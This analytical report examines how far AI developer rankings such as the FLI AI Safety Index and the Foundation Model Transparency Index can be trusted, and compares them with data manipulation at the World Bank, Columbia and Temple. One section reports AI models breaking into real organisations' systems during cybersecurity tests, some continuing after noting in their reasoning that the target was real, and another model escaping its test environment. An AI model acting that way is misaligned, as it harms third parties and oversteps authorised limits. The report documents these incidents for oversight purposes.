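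The team adapted its method from the first Foundation Model Transparency Index. It split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and searched for evidence published by the end of 2024. A company earned a point if its own public documents showed it had met that part of the commitment. In total, the team made 480 scoring decisions.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. Scores were lowest for the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

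These figures cannot show what share of their promises the companies kept, because only one of the eight commitments required them to publish anything. A company may guard its weights well and say nothing about it, since a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the 16 companies largely do not develop their own models and may have few weights to guard. Wang and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

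The study used only information that companies had deliberately published, and excluded press reports, leaks and outside analysis. It therefore compares companies' promises with their own later disclosures. This can show where a company promised action and then reported nothing, but it cannot detect a false claim of success.

A company can also abandon a promise it made sincerely. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Anyone still relying on the earlier documents would be wrong about all four companies, although the documents may have been accurate when published.

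### Incidents that came out after the deadline

For its Summer 2026 index, FLI added an indicator covering serious safety incidents and how companies respond to them, but it counts only incidents that are already public. On 30 July, eight weeks after FLI stopped collecting evidence, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests, and that the first incident happened in April.

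This looks at first like an omission that helped Anthropic keep its place at the top of the index. Whether it was one depends on when the company knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the following timeline:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Earliest incidents |
| 3 June | FLI's evidence window closes |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face |
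| 23 July | Anthropic begins to review its own test records |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified all three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies the three organisations and its testing partner, Irregular |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |

The exercises asked the models to break into fictional companies inside an environment that was meant to be sealed. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular left it connected to the internet, and neither company noticed until July. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) dates the discovery to the week of the announcement, a few days later than Anthropic does, but both dates are well after 3 June.

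On this account, Anthropic was mistaken about its own tests and did not withhold anything from FLI. If FLI had asked in May whether any model had attacked a real organisation, Anthropic could have answered "no" in good faith and been wrong. A legal duty to report incidents would not have helped either, because a company cannot report incidents it has not noticed.

This account is also self-reported. It fits the known sequence of events, and the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected the intrusions either. But outsiders cannot tell whether an employee had read one of the records earlier. When it published the account, Anthropic was discussing an independent review with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR would have access to all the transcripts and could check the date.

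Anthropic had evidence of the incidents before it knew about them. They occurred in six of the 141,006 test runs that its staff reviewed in July. In four of them, the model wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real system, but continued anyway. A person reading those records in the spring would probably have realised what had happened. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the records more thoroughly.

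The incidents would have changed the published result only if reviewers had given them a lot of weight. Anthropic's overall score was 2.66 and OpenAI's was 2.28. If reviewers had lowered Anthropic's mark by a full letter grade in two of the six domains, its score would have fallen to about 2.33, which would still have earned it a C+ and first place.

In September, Google confirmed an incident from a test in May. This would count as an omission from the Summer index only if Google knew about the incident by 3 June, which the September confirmation does not show by itself.

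### How many cases of each kind?

Few of the comparisons above identify both a developer and a cause, so the counts are small.

| Kind of problem | Cases at a named developer | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Error | One: Anthropic's belief that its test environment was sealed, which led to three incidents | Whether any employee noticed before July |
| Differing test conditions | One: the comparison of PaLM with GPT-3.5 | How many of the 94 gaps between organisations have this cause |
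| Selective disclosure | None established | How often developers publish results only for models with safeguards, and what the empty benchmark entries would contain |
| Falsehood | None established | Whether xAI knew that its description of its legal status was untrue |

Wang and colleagues' low scores do not fit any row of the table, because a missing document may mean that a developer broke its promise or that it kept the promise without publishing the evidence. The table also omits Epoch's eight comparisons because they showed no significant difference to explain.

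The xAI case comes closest to a lie. The company told a court that it was still a benefit corporation, which was untrue, but a lawyer relying on an old file could have made the claim without knowing it was false. A false statement about an unpublished safety test would be much harder to detect.

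## What irregularities have been found in published rankings?

The indices that grade AI developers are only a few years old, so irregularities are better documented in older rankings. World Bank managers had staff change figures that had already passed review. Two American universities sent inaccurate figures to a ranking publisher. The known problems in AI indices are much smaller, and most appear to be proofreading errors.

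### Doing Business

*Doing Business* was the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their rules made it to run a company. The 2019 round covered 190 economies and combined about 490,000 data points into 41 indicators. The Bank collected the data through questionnaires sent to private-sector experts in each country, so most of it did not come from the governments the Bank ranked.

A topic leader, a data reviewer and a data manager approved each set of figures in turn. Managers then discussed the results, and the draft went to the whole World Bank for comment. The improper changes came after these checks and affected four economies in two editions. Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data* gives the corrected positions.

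| Edition | Economy | Changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | China | Three figures, on starting a business, legal rights in lending, and paying taxes | Ranked 78th instead of 85th |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Two figures, on legal rights and the time needed to comply with value added tax | Named the most improved economy, which it was not |
| 2020 | United Arab Emirates | One figure, to match the Saudi tax change | None; it stayed 16th |
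| 2020 | Azerbaijan | Three reforms left out | Missed a place among the ten most improved |

*Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) is the fullest account, produced by the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank hired in January 2021. It reconstructs the China case almost hour by hour. On 16 October 2017, a manager approved the final report for printing, with China in 85th place. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, told the team to calculate China's rank with Hong Kong's data included. China would have ranked 70th, but Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, ruled out including Hong Kong for political reasons. Staff next considered scoring China on the better of its two surveyed cities, Beijing and Shanghai, instead of a weighted average, but that method would have lifted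 rival countries too.

A small group of managers then looked for individual figures that they could defend changing. They worked with Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva. A Chinese law on secured lending suited their purpose because experts already disagreed about its effect and no other country had the same law. Three changes together raised China's score by less than one point, which was enough to move it up seven places, back to its rank from the year before.

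The Bank was negotiating a capital increase with its member countries at the time, and senior Chinese officials had complained repeatedly about the ranking. Machen and colleagues say their findings do not imply any misconduct by those officials.

Two years later, the draft list of the most improved economies had Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. Djankov, by then a director in the department that produced the report, told the team to find a way to move Jordan out of first place. An employee he sent to Jordan to check its reforms reported that the data were correct. The team raised Saudi Arabia's score instead. Djankov also suspected Azerbaijan's government of influencing the experts who answered the questionnaires. The team rechecked the country's data and confirmed the large majority of its reforms, but he had three of them left out anyway.

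An audit of the submitted figures would therefore have missed most of the irregularities. Staff rechecked the evidence for Jordan and Azerbaijan, and it was largely sound, but a manager overrode it. An effective check would have compared the approved data with the printed report and had someone outside the team ask for a reason for every difference.

The World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020), reports that staff made 112 changes to the 2018, 2019 and 2020 editions after circulating the drafts. Checking them all would have been manageable. Only the nine improper changes lacked a properly documented reason. The Bank had no record of senior management approving any of the 112.

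Five of the nine improper changes went through all three reviewers in the ordinary review, who worked for the same managers as the rest of the team. Staff had skipped or failed to record this review in 37% of cases before the 2018 draft circulated. That fell to 0.05% for the 2020 draft, yet the 2020 edition contained six of the nine improper changes. Eleven people could also unlock a country's data after review, and the system kept no record when they did.

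### How the changes came to light

The Bank's auditors interviewed 15 members of the team. Nine said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and eight said they had done so. Those eight had reported the changes to management in June 2020, more than two and a half years after the China changes and about eight months after the 2020 edition appeared.

The team did not approach the department's management until Djankov had left the Bank, and they had reasons to wait. Machen and colleagues found that staff believed the orders about China came from the top of the Bank. Djankov had also told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would learn of any complaint. Some employees were on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States if they lost those contracts.

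The World Bank's *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020) made the problem public on 27 August. In December, the World Bank (2020) published its corrections for the four economies and an internal audit team's verification of them. WilmerHale investigated who had ordered the changes but did not re-examine the data. Its lawyers collected about five million documents, read the 80,000 that looked most relevant and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They could not recover data from staff mobile phones because the Bank wipes phones when employees leave or get new ones.

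Those accused dispute parts of this account:

- Kim said that his aides might have mistaken his interest in China's rank for an instruction to improve it. Machen and colleagues found no evidence that he directly ordered an illegitimate change.
- Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved. By 2021 she was head of the International Monetary Fund, and Gold (2021), in *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*, reported that she rejected the findings about her role. The Fund's executive board reviewed the matter that October and said that the evidence did not conclusively show she had acted improperly.
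- Djankov said that he had played no part in revising the 2018 report and had been in London for most of the period. The investigators did not believe him, because e-mails showed him approving the changes and entry records placed him in the Bank's Washington offices. He defended leaving out the Azerbaijani reforms as the correct decision.

One of Djankov's decisions is harder to classify. He introduced a new way of scoring the protection of minority investors earlier than planned, after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change also affected many other countries' scores. The Bank's management considered the new method technically sound but objected to the timing and the lack of consultation. Staff told the investigators that it was against policy to announce and apply a new method in the same year, but nobody could produce a written rule.

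### The end of the series and its successor

The World Bank (2021) ended *Doing Business* on 16 September 2021, the day after the date on WilmerHale's report. The corrected historical data are still available in the World Bank's *Doing Business* archive.

Before that, management had planned to send any late changes back to everyone who had reviewed the draft, at least two weeks before publication, and to publish the reasons for its scoring decisions. Machen and colleagues also recommended routine audits by someone outside the team, keeping the rankings within the team until they were final, and giving outside researchers the underlying data. They were concerned about the Bank's consultancy work as well. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on matters that *Doing Business* scored, so a better Saudi result would have made that advice look effective.

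The successor, *Business Ready*, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank publishes its detailed data and scoring method so that outsiders can recalculate the results. The report gives scores by topic but no overall ranking, so governments have no single position to lobby over.

But recalculation won't reveal a figure that a manager changed before the data were published, because an outsider will get the same wrong score as the Bank. Readers would also need a log showing each late change and who approved it.

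### Columbia University

The magazine *U.S. News & World Report* ranks American universities partly on figures the universities supply, much as the AI Safety Index uses companies' survey answers. In September 2021, it ranked Columbia University joint second in the country.

Michael Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, doubted the figures behind that result. In February 2022 he published *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia's U.S. News Ranking* on his website. He had no special access to the university's records. He counted enrolments in Columbia's online class directory, looked up the qualifications of individual teachers, and compared the university's claims with data it had given the federal government.

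| Figure | Columbia's claim | Thaddeus's finding | Columbia's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate classes with fewer than 20 students | 82.5% | 62.7% to 66.9% | 57.1% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree in their field | 100% | At least 66 of 958 did not have one | 95.3% |

He also questioned Columbia's claim that it spent 3.1 billion dollars on teaching in a year, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. He argued that the total probably included the cost of treating patients at the university's medical centre. This dispute is partly about what counts as teaching, unlike the errors in the reported class sizes.

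Columbia at first defended its data. At the end of June 2022 it said it would not submit figures for the next ranking while it reviewed its data, and *U.S. News* soon removed the university from the current ranking. In September Columbia admitted it had misreported class sizes and faculty qualifications, blaming outdated or incorrect methods. Three days later *U.S. News* ranked it 18th in the new ranking.

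Columbia's fall from second to 18th is not a reliable measure of how much the false figures had raised its rank, because the university supplied no data that year and *U.S. News* had to use other sources and its own estimates. The episode also did not establish that anyone at Columbia had lied. On class sizes, however, the university's own count turned out to be even lower than its critic's estimate.

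### Temple University

A criminal trial established that misreporting at Temple University in Philadelphia was intentional. *U.S. News* ranked the online business degree at Temple's Fox School of Business first in the country every year from 2015 to 2018. For the 2018 ranking, the school claimed that all of its new students had submitted scores from a standard admissions test, when only about 20% had.

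The difference mattered because *U.S. News* reduced the credit for test scores if fewer than 75% of new students had submitted them. A small group of students with good scores could raise the whole programme's ranking only if the school claimed nearly everyone had taken the test. False figures also helped the school's part-time degree, which rose from 53rd in 2014 to 7th in 2017.

School staff noticed the error soon after the January 2018 ranking came out, and the school reported it to *U.S. News*, which withdrew the programme's rank. Temple then hired a law firm, which concluded in July that the school had knowingly submitted false data for several years. The firm also found that the dean, Moshe Porat, had disbanded a committee that used to check the figures before submission.

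Federal prosecutors charged Porat and two colleagues in 2021. The colleagues pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Porat of conspiracy and wire fraud that November. A judge later sentenced him to 14 months in prison. Prosecutors had internal e-mails and testimony from people who worked for him, which a ranking publisher could not have obtained by asking the school.

### Revisions to the first AI Safety Index

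As of October 2026, no company or government has been publicly proven to have given an AI safety index a falsified input. Even AI21 Labs' very wide carbon estimate has not been shown to be false. The other AI indices also don't appear to have published a correction that changed a grade or rank. But there is so little checking that this is only weak evidence that the inputs are accurate.

Readers can examine how publishers handle their own reports. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), the first edition, exists in at least two versions. The original, dated 11 December 2024, praises "Meta and Meta" for offsetting their carbon emissions. In a version dated 27 May 2025, the institute corrected this to Anthropic and Meta and added a missing line to the table of contents. The published scores are the same in both versions. The later version still has the December date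 on its cover, so readers cannot tell from the cover which version they have.

The later version still has two other discrepancies. Four of the six companies' overall scores equal the average of their six domain scores, but the other two are slightly lower. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, has an average of about 1.13 and a printed score of 1.11, while Meta has an average of 0.67 and a printed score of 0.65. The differences are slightly too large to be rounding, but they don't affect any letter grade or rank.

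The other irregularity concerns a bonus that FLI had told its reviewers it would add to the scores of the two smaller companies, xAI and Zhipu AI, but later decided not to apply. FLI disclosed the decision and stated that it had not affected the ranking. Whether that is true depends on the size of the bonus, which the report describes in two ways. In the reviewers' instructions, it is a third of a grade step. If a step is the distance from C to C+, this is about 0.1 points, and Zhipu AI would have stayed fourth. In the method section, it is a third of a point, which would have raised Zhipu AI from 1.11 to 1.44 and put it third, ahead of OpenAI on 1.32.

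The 2024 edition contains a more substantial mistake. It describes xAI as formally registered as a public benefit corporation, a status the company had given up seven months earlier. The May 2025 version repeats the claim. FLI's staff may have relied on xAI's description of itself, but they could just as easily have relied on an old registration or press report.

The effect on xAI's grade was probably small, because reviewers gave it an F for governance anyway, with a score of 0.57. A zero there would have lowered its overall score only from 0.75 to about 0.66. That would have changed its D- to an F and left it roughly level with Meta, which came last.

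### Inconsistencies in the Summer 2026 edition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) published its Summer 2026 edition as both a web page and a PDF, and the two describe the grading scale differently. The web page lists only whole letters, A to F, while the PDF includes plus and minus grades and starts at 4.3 for an A+. Companies received grades such as C+ and D-, so the PDF is the better guide to what the reviewers did. The web page also dates the first edition to November 2024, but that edition's cover says December, and FLI was collecting evidence for it until 27 November.

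The Future of Life Institute refers to "eight companies" in the PDF's method summary but then names nine, the number it correctly gives elsewhere in the PDF. It also writes in the summary of findings that no company scored above a C- for existential safety, but the highest grade in the results table is a D+.

None of these slips suggests that a company misreported anything, and none changes a score, but nobody seems to have compared the final text line by line with the tables. Readers can report such errors to an e-mail address on FLI's web page. They are less likely to find errors in the grades, because FLI keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential. Readers can see the evidence and the average but cannot check that the average is right. There is no sign that anyone at FLI has altered a grade, but if someone did, outsiders would be no more able to notice than readers of *Doing Business*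 were.

### Who noticed, and how long it took

| Problem | Who noticed | Evidence | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Doing Business* 2018 | Eight staff who had manipulated data | What they had seen and done, later backed by e-mails and entry records | About 2 years and 8 months |
| *Doing Business* 2020 | The same staff | The same | About 8 months |
| Columbia | One of its own professors | Public class listings, teachers' qualifications and government data | About 5 months after the ranking |
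| Temple | Staff at the business school | The school's admissions records | Weeks for the last false figure, about 3 years for the first |
| "Meta and Meta" | Not stated | The sentence itself | Up to 5½ months |
| xAI's legal status in the 2024 AI Safety Index | Not stated | Changes to the company's charter | More than 5 months |

In every serious case, the first people to raise the alarm worked for the institution. The publisher's routine checks caught none of these cases. Only Thaddeus uncovered the problem entirely from public sources, because Columbia happened to list its classes online and he could count them. There is no comparable public record of AI companies' whistleblowing cases or unpublished safety tests.

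## How do definitions and cut-offs change a score?

The scandals at the World Bank, Columbia and Temple involved wrong or missing figures. But a score can change even when every figure behind it is accurate, because someone has to choose the scoring rules and cut-offs. A scoring rule defines which disclosures or practices earn credit on an indicator. A cut-off is the number at which a score moves into a different grade or category.

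### What earns a point

The 2023 and 2024 editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) gave developers a point for clearly describing several of their model's capabilities, even if the description was incomplete. Wan and colleagues later decided this was too generous, because readers learn almost nothing from being told that a language model is capable of "text generation". For 2025, they asked for a list of the capabilities the developer had specifically optimised during post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how the model behaves. Seven of the 13 companies provided one. A company that resubmitted its 2024 answer could have lost the point despite disclosing the same information as before.

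The team also tightened its rule on reproducibility in the 2025 edition, which requires developers to publish the code and prompts for their evaluations. Earlier editions had no clear standard for deciding whether outsiders could repeat an evaluation. Twelve companies published evaluations of their models' capabilities, but only AI21 Labs and IBM met the new standard.

The effect on the capabilities scores was large. In 2025 there were four capabilities indicators: 7 companies scored on the list of optimised capabilities, 12 on evaluation results, 2 on reproducibility, and none on the overlap between training data and test questions. Together they earned 21 of 52 possible points, or 40%. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reported 89% on a different set of five indicators. Nearly all the companies still published their evaluation results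 in 2025, but someone comparing the two percentages would think they had become secretive about capabilities.

Other changes made points easier to get. The index used to cover every source of training data and now covers only the five largest. A developer can also earn a point for information it doesn't have, if it says so and names the party that does. Suppose two developers publish no figure for the electricity used in training. One rents computing power and gets the point by explaining that it never received the figure and naming its cloud provider. The other gets no point because it owns its data centre and knows the figure.

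There is a reasonable case for this rule, since readers learn whom to ask and companies don't lose points for lacking data that someone else controls. But a company can get full marks without providing full information. Writer scored 100% on usage data, yet Wan and colleagues found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its main model. Writer and IBM had both explained that they lack this information because their customers hold it, and these explanations probably earned them some of their points.

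Developers have sometimes earned points for having nothing to report. In 2024 the index had seven indicators on the workers who label or write training data, covering, for example, their wages and location. Three developers, including Microsoft and Mistral, said they used no such workers from outside their own organisations. The average score for these indicators was 50%, but Bommasani and colleagues calculated that it was 36% among the other 11 developers. For both figures to be right, the three must have received full or nearly full marks. A developer could therefore gain about seven points out of 100 by truthfully saying that it used no such outside workers.

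Rules about refusals to disclose could matter even more. Bommasani and colleagues wrote that developers earned points for explicitly stating that they did not share information about an indicator. In 2025, Amazon said it did not disclose the information for 33 indicators, Google said the same for 30, and Anthropic called the information proprietary for 27. If Amazon's 33 statements earned nothing in 2025, and the old rule would have given it a point for each, Amazon would have scored 72 instead of 39 under that rule.

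The scorers probably never applied the old rule that literally. In 2024, Aleph Alpha explained that it could not share its training data because German copyright law required it to delete that data, and it apparently got no point for the explanation. Still, readers need to know how scorers treat a refusal before they can interpret a total score.

### Why did the FMTI average fall from 58 to 41?

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) fell from 57.93 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025. Between the two editions, the FMTI team rewrote most of its indicators, changed the set of companies it scored, and wrote some of the reports that companies had written themselves the year before. Some companies also withdrew information. Exame called the drop a plunge in the transparency of AI companies in its headline, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that several of these changes may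 have contributed to it.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how much the change of companies mattered, but Wan and colleagues give two scores each for Anthropic (46 and 43) and Meta (31 and 28). Only the higher score for each company is consistent with the published average, so the higher scores are presumably right.

| Group | Average score | Effect on the overall average |
|---|---|---|
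| Five developers scored only in 2024 | 62.6 | −2.6 |
| Nine developers scored in both years | 55.3 in 2024, 49.2 in 2025 | −6.1 |
| Four developers new in 2025 | 21.5 | −8.5 |
| Total | | −17.2 |

On this calculation, the change of companies accounts for 11.1 points of the fall, or nearly two-thirds. The group behind the model StarCoder had the highest score of 2024, 85, and was not in the 2025 edition. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined, and Midjourney and xAI received the lowest scores of the year. If the nine returning companies had kept their 2024 scores, the average would still have dropped by 13 points, to 44.9. This drop is larger than 11.1 points because the table's figure comes from comparing the newcomers with the nine companies' actual 2025 scores, which were lower than their 2024 scores.

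Those nine did score lower, by about 6 points on average:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 | The company |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 | The company |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 | The company |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 | The FMTI team |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 | The company |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 | The company |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 | The company |
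| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 | The company |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 | The FMTI team |

All nine companies wrote their own reports in 2024. Anthropic and Mistral did not do so in 2025, and they account for 42 of the 55 points that the group lost overall. The average of the other seven fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1, because large gains by IBM and Writer partly offset losses by the other five.

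The 42 points can't all be attributed to the change of author. Anthropic lost only 5 points, slightly less than Google, which wrote its own report. Anthropic had also corrected the team's draft during the company response phase. Mistral lost 37, but the team assessed a different kind of product. Mistral's main model in 2024 was Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and in 2025 it was Medium 3, which Mistral keeps on its own servers. Mistral had also earned about seven points in 2024 by saying it used no outside data workers. In 2025 it scored zero on training data, computing power and the other resources that go into a model.

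Wan and colleagues offer a test of how much a company's score depends on who writes its report. They looked at six indicators whose evidence is public by nature, such as terms of use or downloadable model weights, so the team could find it without the company's help. Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 4.6 points out of 6 on these indicators, and the others averaged 3.5. On the whole index, the averages were about 54 and 25. The companies that wrote reports were therefore more open anyway, but the gap is much wider where the information is harder to find. Writing a report probably raises a company's score, but this comparison isn't enough to determine by how much.

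The same effect had pushed the average up a year earlier. The FMTI team gathered all the information itself in 2023 but required companies to submit reports in 2024, when the average rose from 37 to 58. Bommasani and colleagues calculated that information first published during the 2024 process added 14.2 points, without which that year's average would have been about 44. Readers gained facts that had not been public before, but much of this gain depended on companies agreeing to fill in a form.

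Some companies did also disclose less about their newest models than they had about earlier ones. In 2024, AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Neither disclosed the equivalent in 2025. Meta had listed the kinds of behaviour that its Llama 2 model should avoid, such as giving unqualified medical advice, but published no such list for Llama 4.

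Some withdrawals did not affect a score. For its older model, AI21 Labs reported using 768 Nvidia processors and 2,048 Google processors. For its newer one, it reported about 1,500 processors in total, split roughly 60:40 between Nvidia and Google. Wan and colleagues cite this vaguer answer as a change that made no difference to the score. Meta had reported the number of processors it used, but later gave only their type and the total hours they ran, which Wan and colleagues count as a partial withdrawal.

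The published data do not show how much of the decline came from stricter rules. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same in 2025, while 36 were modified, split or merged versions of old ones and 55 were new. Wan and colleagues use the nine unchanged indicators to look for withdrawals, but they give examples rather than a total. Those nine could explain at most nine points of any company's change.

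The team could measure the effect of the rule changes by scoring the 2024 reports again under the 2025 definitions. This would work for the modified indicators but not for many of the new ones, because companies were not asked those questions in 2024. Until someone does this, the evidence supports a weaker claim than the headline made. Five of the seven returning companies that wrote their own reports scored lower under mostly different rules, and several companies stopped publishing particular facts.

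### When is an evaluator independent?

The definition of "independent" can change a score as much as a new indicator can. In its AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gives companies credit when unaffiliated experts test a model before release. In 2026, FLI began asking companies about their financial, governance and commercial ties to each outside evaluator. The answers will have little effect unless someone decides which ties matter and how strong they have to be.

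Suppose a developer hires a testing firm to find out whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The firm designs its own tests and receives a fixed fee whatever it finds. Under a loose definition, an evaluator is independent if it is a separate organisation and its fee does not depend on the result. A stricter definition might add three conditions, and the firm could fail all of them:

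| Type of tie | The firm's situation | Strict condition |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | The developer's investment fund owns 4% of the firm | The developer owns no shares |
| Governance | A former executive of the developer sits on the firm's board | No recent employee of the developer is on the board |
| Commercial | The developer supplies $3 million of the firm's $10 million in revenue | No client supplies more than 25% of revenue |

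Now suppose the fund sells its shares and the former executive resigns. The firm still fails, because 30% of its revenue comes from the developer. It then signs $3 million of new contracts with other clients. The developer's share falls to $3 million of $13 million, or 23%, and the firm passes, although its testers, methods and findings about the model haven't changed.

The 25% limit is invented, and FLI publishes no such number. FLI says its new questions let it record all of a company's outside testing and judge separately how independent each evaluator is. This is better than a yes-or-no test, since a firm that earns 26% of its revenue from a developer is hardly less independent than one that earns 24%. But it leaves the judgement to reviewers, and two of them could read the same answer and disagree about whether the firm counts as independent.

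Reviewers may already set a high standard for independence. In the previous edition of its index, from December 2025, the Future of Life Institute reported that reviewers did not consider companies' outside evaluators truly independent. It also advised Google DeepMind not to choose and pay evaluators selectively. If payment by the developer were enough to disqualify an evaluator, few commercial testing firms would qualify, and companies would have to rely on governments, charities or volunteers.

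The FMTI avoids the problem with a less demanding indicator, which gives a point to any company that names the parties it has contracted to evaluate risks. A developer that named the hypothetical firm would get the point despite all three ties. Five companies received it in 2025: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. A developer could therefore get full credit in one index and little in another for the same contract, and both results would follow from the published definitions.

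The effect of the new questions on the AI Safety Index is hard to see so far. Anthropic and OpenAI both fell from a B to a C+ for risk assessment between the two editions. Reviewers might have judged the companies' evaluators more strictly, but they also had new evidence on other indicators, and the panel had changed.

### How close are companies to the next grade?

On FLI's scale, a company needs a score of at least 2.7 for an overall grade of B-, 2.3 for a C+, 2.0 for a C, 1.7 for a C-, and so on down to 0.7 for a D-. Anything below 0.7 is an F.

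OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in December 2025 to 2.28 in the summer of 2026, crossing the 2.3 boundary and lowering its grade from a C+ to a C. Google DeepMind's score fell more than twice as much, from 2.08 to 2.01, but its grade stayed at C. In FLI's results table, OpenAI and DeepSeek have the same downward arrow, although DeepSeek's score fell by 0.55, from 1.02 to 0.47.

The small change in OpenAI's overall grade also hides larger changes that almost cancelled out. Its grades fell for risk assessment, governance and information sharing, but rose for current harms and existential safety. Any of those five grades is a better guide to how OpenAI's safety practices changed than the overall letter.

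FLI could reasonably have given each company the letter whose value is closest to its score. That would have changed six of the nine grades, all of them upwards:

| Company | Score | Published grade | Closest grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D |
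| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

One of FLI's main findings is that three companies failed, one each from the United States, China and Europe. If FLI had given each company the grade closest to its score, only Mistral would have failed, even though the companies' scores and order would have been the same.

The F also spans 0.7 points, while most letters on the scale span 0.3 or 0.4. A company can average an F in a domain even if some reviewers gave it a passing grade. This must have happened to Mistral, which has an F in five domains and a D- in the sixth, information sharing. Even the highest possible D- would contribute less than 0.17 to its overall score of 0.33, so the five Fs can't all be zeros.

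### What can one reviewer change?

If k reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a grade by 0.3, the domain score moves by 0.3/k. The overall score, which is the average of six domains, moves by a sixth of that:

change in overall score = 0.3 / (6k)

Not all seven of FLI's reviewers graded every domain, so k, the number of reviewers per domain, is unknown. If five reviewers graded each domain, one such change would move the overall score by 0.3/30, or 0.01. With seven reviewers the score would move by about 0.007, and with three by about 0.017.

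If there were five reviewers, OpenAI needed two of the 30 decisions to be more favourable to keep its C+. Two less favourable decisions would have dropped Google DeepMind to a C-, and three would have dropped Meta from a D+ to a D. The steps are larger for xAI because raising a grade from F to D- adds 0.7 instead of 0.3. Each such change would add about 0.023 to xAI's overall score, so three would have raised the score from 0.65 to 0.72 and the overall grade from an F to a D-.

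Replacing a reviewer can change a score more than a reviewer changing their mind. Between the two editions, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left the panel and Robert Trager joined. If each domain had five reviewers, and a new reviewer graded all six domains 0.3 points lower than the person they replaced would have, a company's overall score would fall by 0.06, twice as much as OpenAI's did. There is no evidence that Trager is stricter than the two who left, but a fall of 0.03 is too small to show that OpenAI's practices got worse.

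Differences of this size still matter to the companies, whose grades appear in headlines. FLI could reduce the problem by publishing the range of grades without naming the reviewers. Readers could then see whether the reviewers agreed on OpenAI's C or were split between B and D.

We can't calculate how much a single piece of evidence contributes to a reviewer's grade in the FLI index, because reviewers set their own weights within a domain. If they all weighted the four governance indicators equally, each would count for 1/24 of the overall score, but they don't have to. The calculation is easy in the FMTI because each indicator is worth exactly one point.

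Google DeepMind received 5.6 out of 10 for the quality of its whistleblowing policy, a score that rests on survey answers outsiders cannot check. No formula converts that score into a letter grade, so if the true figure were 4.6, the reviewers might all leave their governance grades as they were, and the overall score would not change. If they all took off 0.3 points, the overall score would fall from 2.01 to 1.96, and the company's published grade would drop to a C-.

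FLI acknowledges that giving experts this freedom makes it harder to keep grades consistent. Fixed weights would prevent reviewers from responding to a serious problem that the index's designers had not foreseen. But they would also let FLI work out in advance which survey answers could change a grade, and so which were most worth checking.

### Scope, measurement and weight

Financial firms have been rating companies on environmental, social and governance performance for much longer than anyone has rated AI developers, and they often disagree. Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022), in *Aggregate Confusion*, compared the ratings of six agencies and divided the disagreement into three parts:

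| Source of disagreement | Meaning | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Agencies assess the same subject in different ways, such as judging labour practices by staff turnover or by court cases | 56% |
| Scope | Agencies cover different subjects, such as when only one of them considers lobbying | 38% |
| Weight | Agencies give the same subject different importance | 6% |

Nobody has published the same calculation for AI indices, but the three headings help to explain why their results differ. Seven companies appear in both the 2025 FMTI and the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index. The correlation between their rankings is about 0.71, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. Anthropic ranks first of the seven in both. xAI's rank differs most, at fourth in the AI Safety Index and last in the FMTI. With so few companies, moving xAI alone would change the correlation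 considerably.

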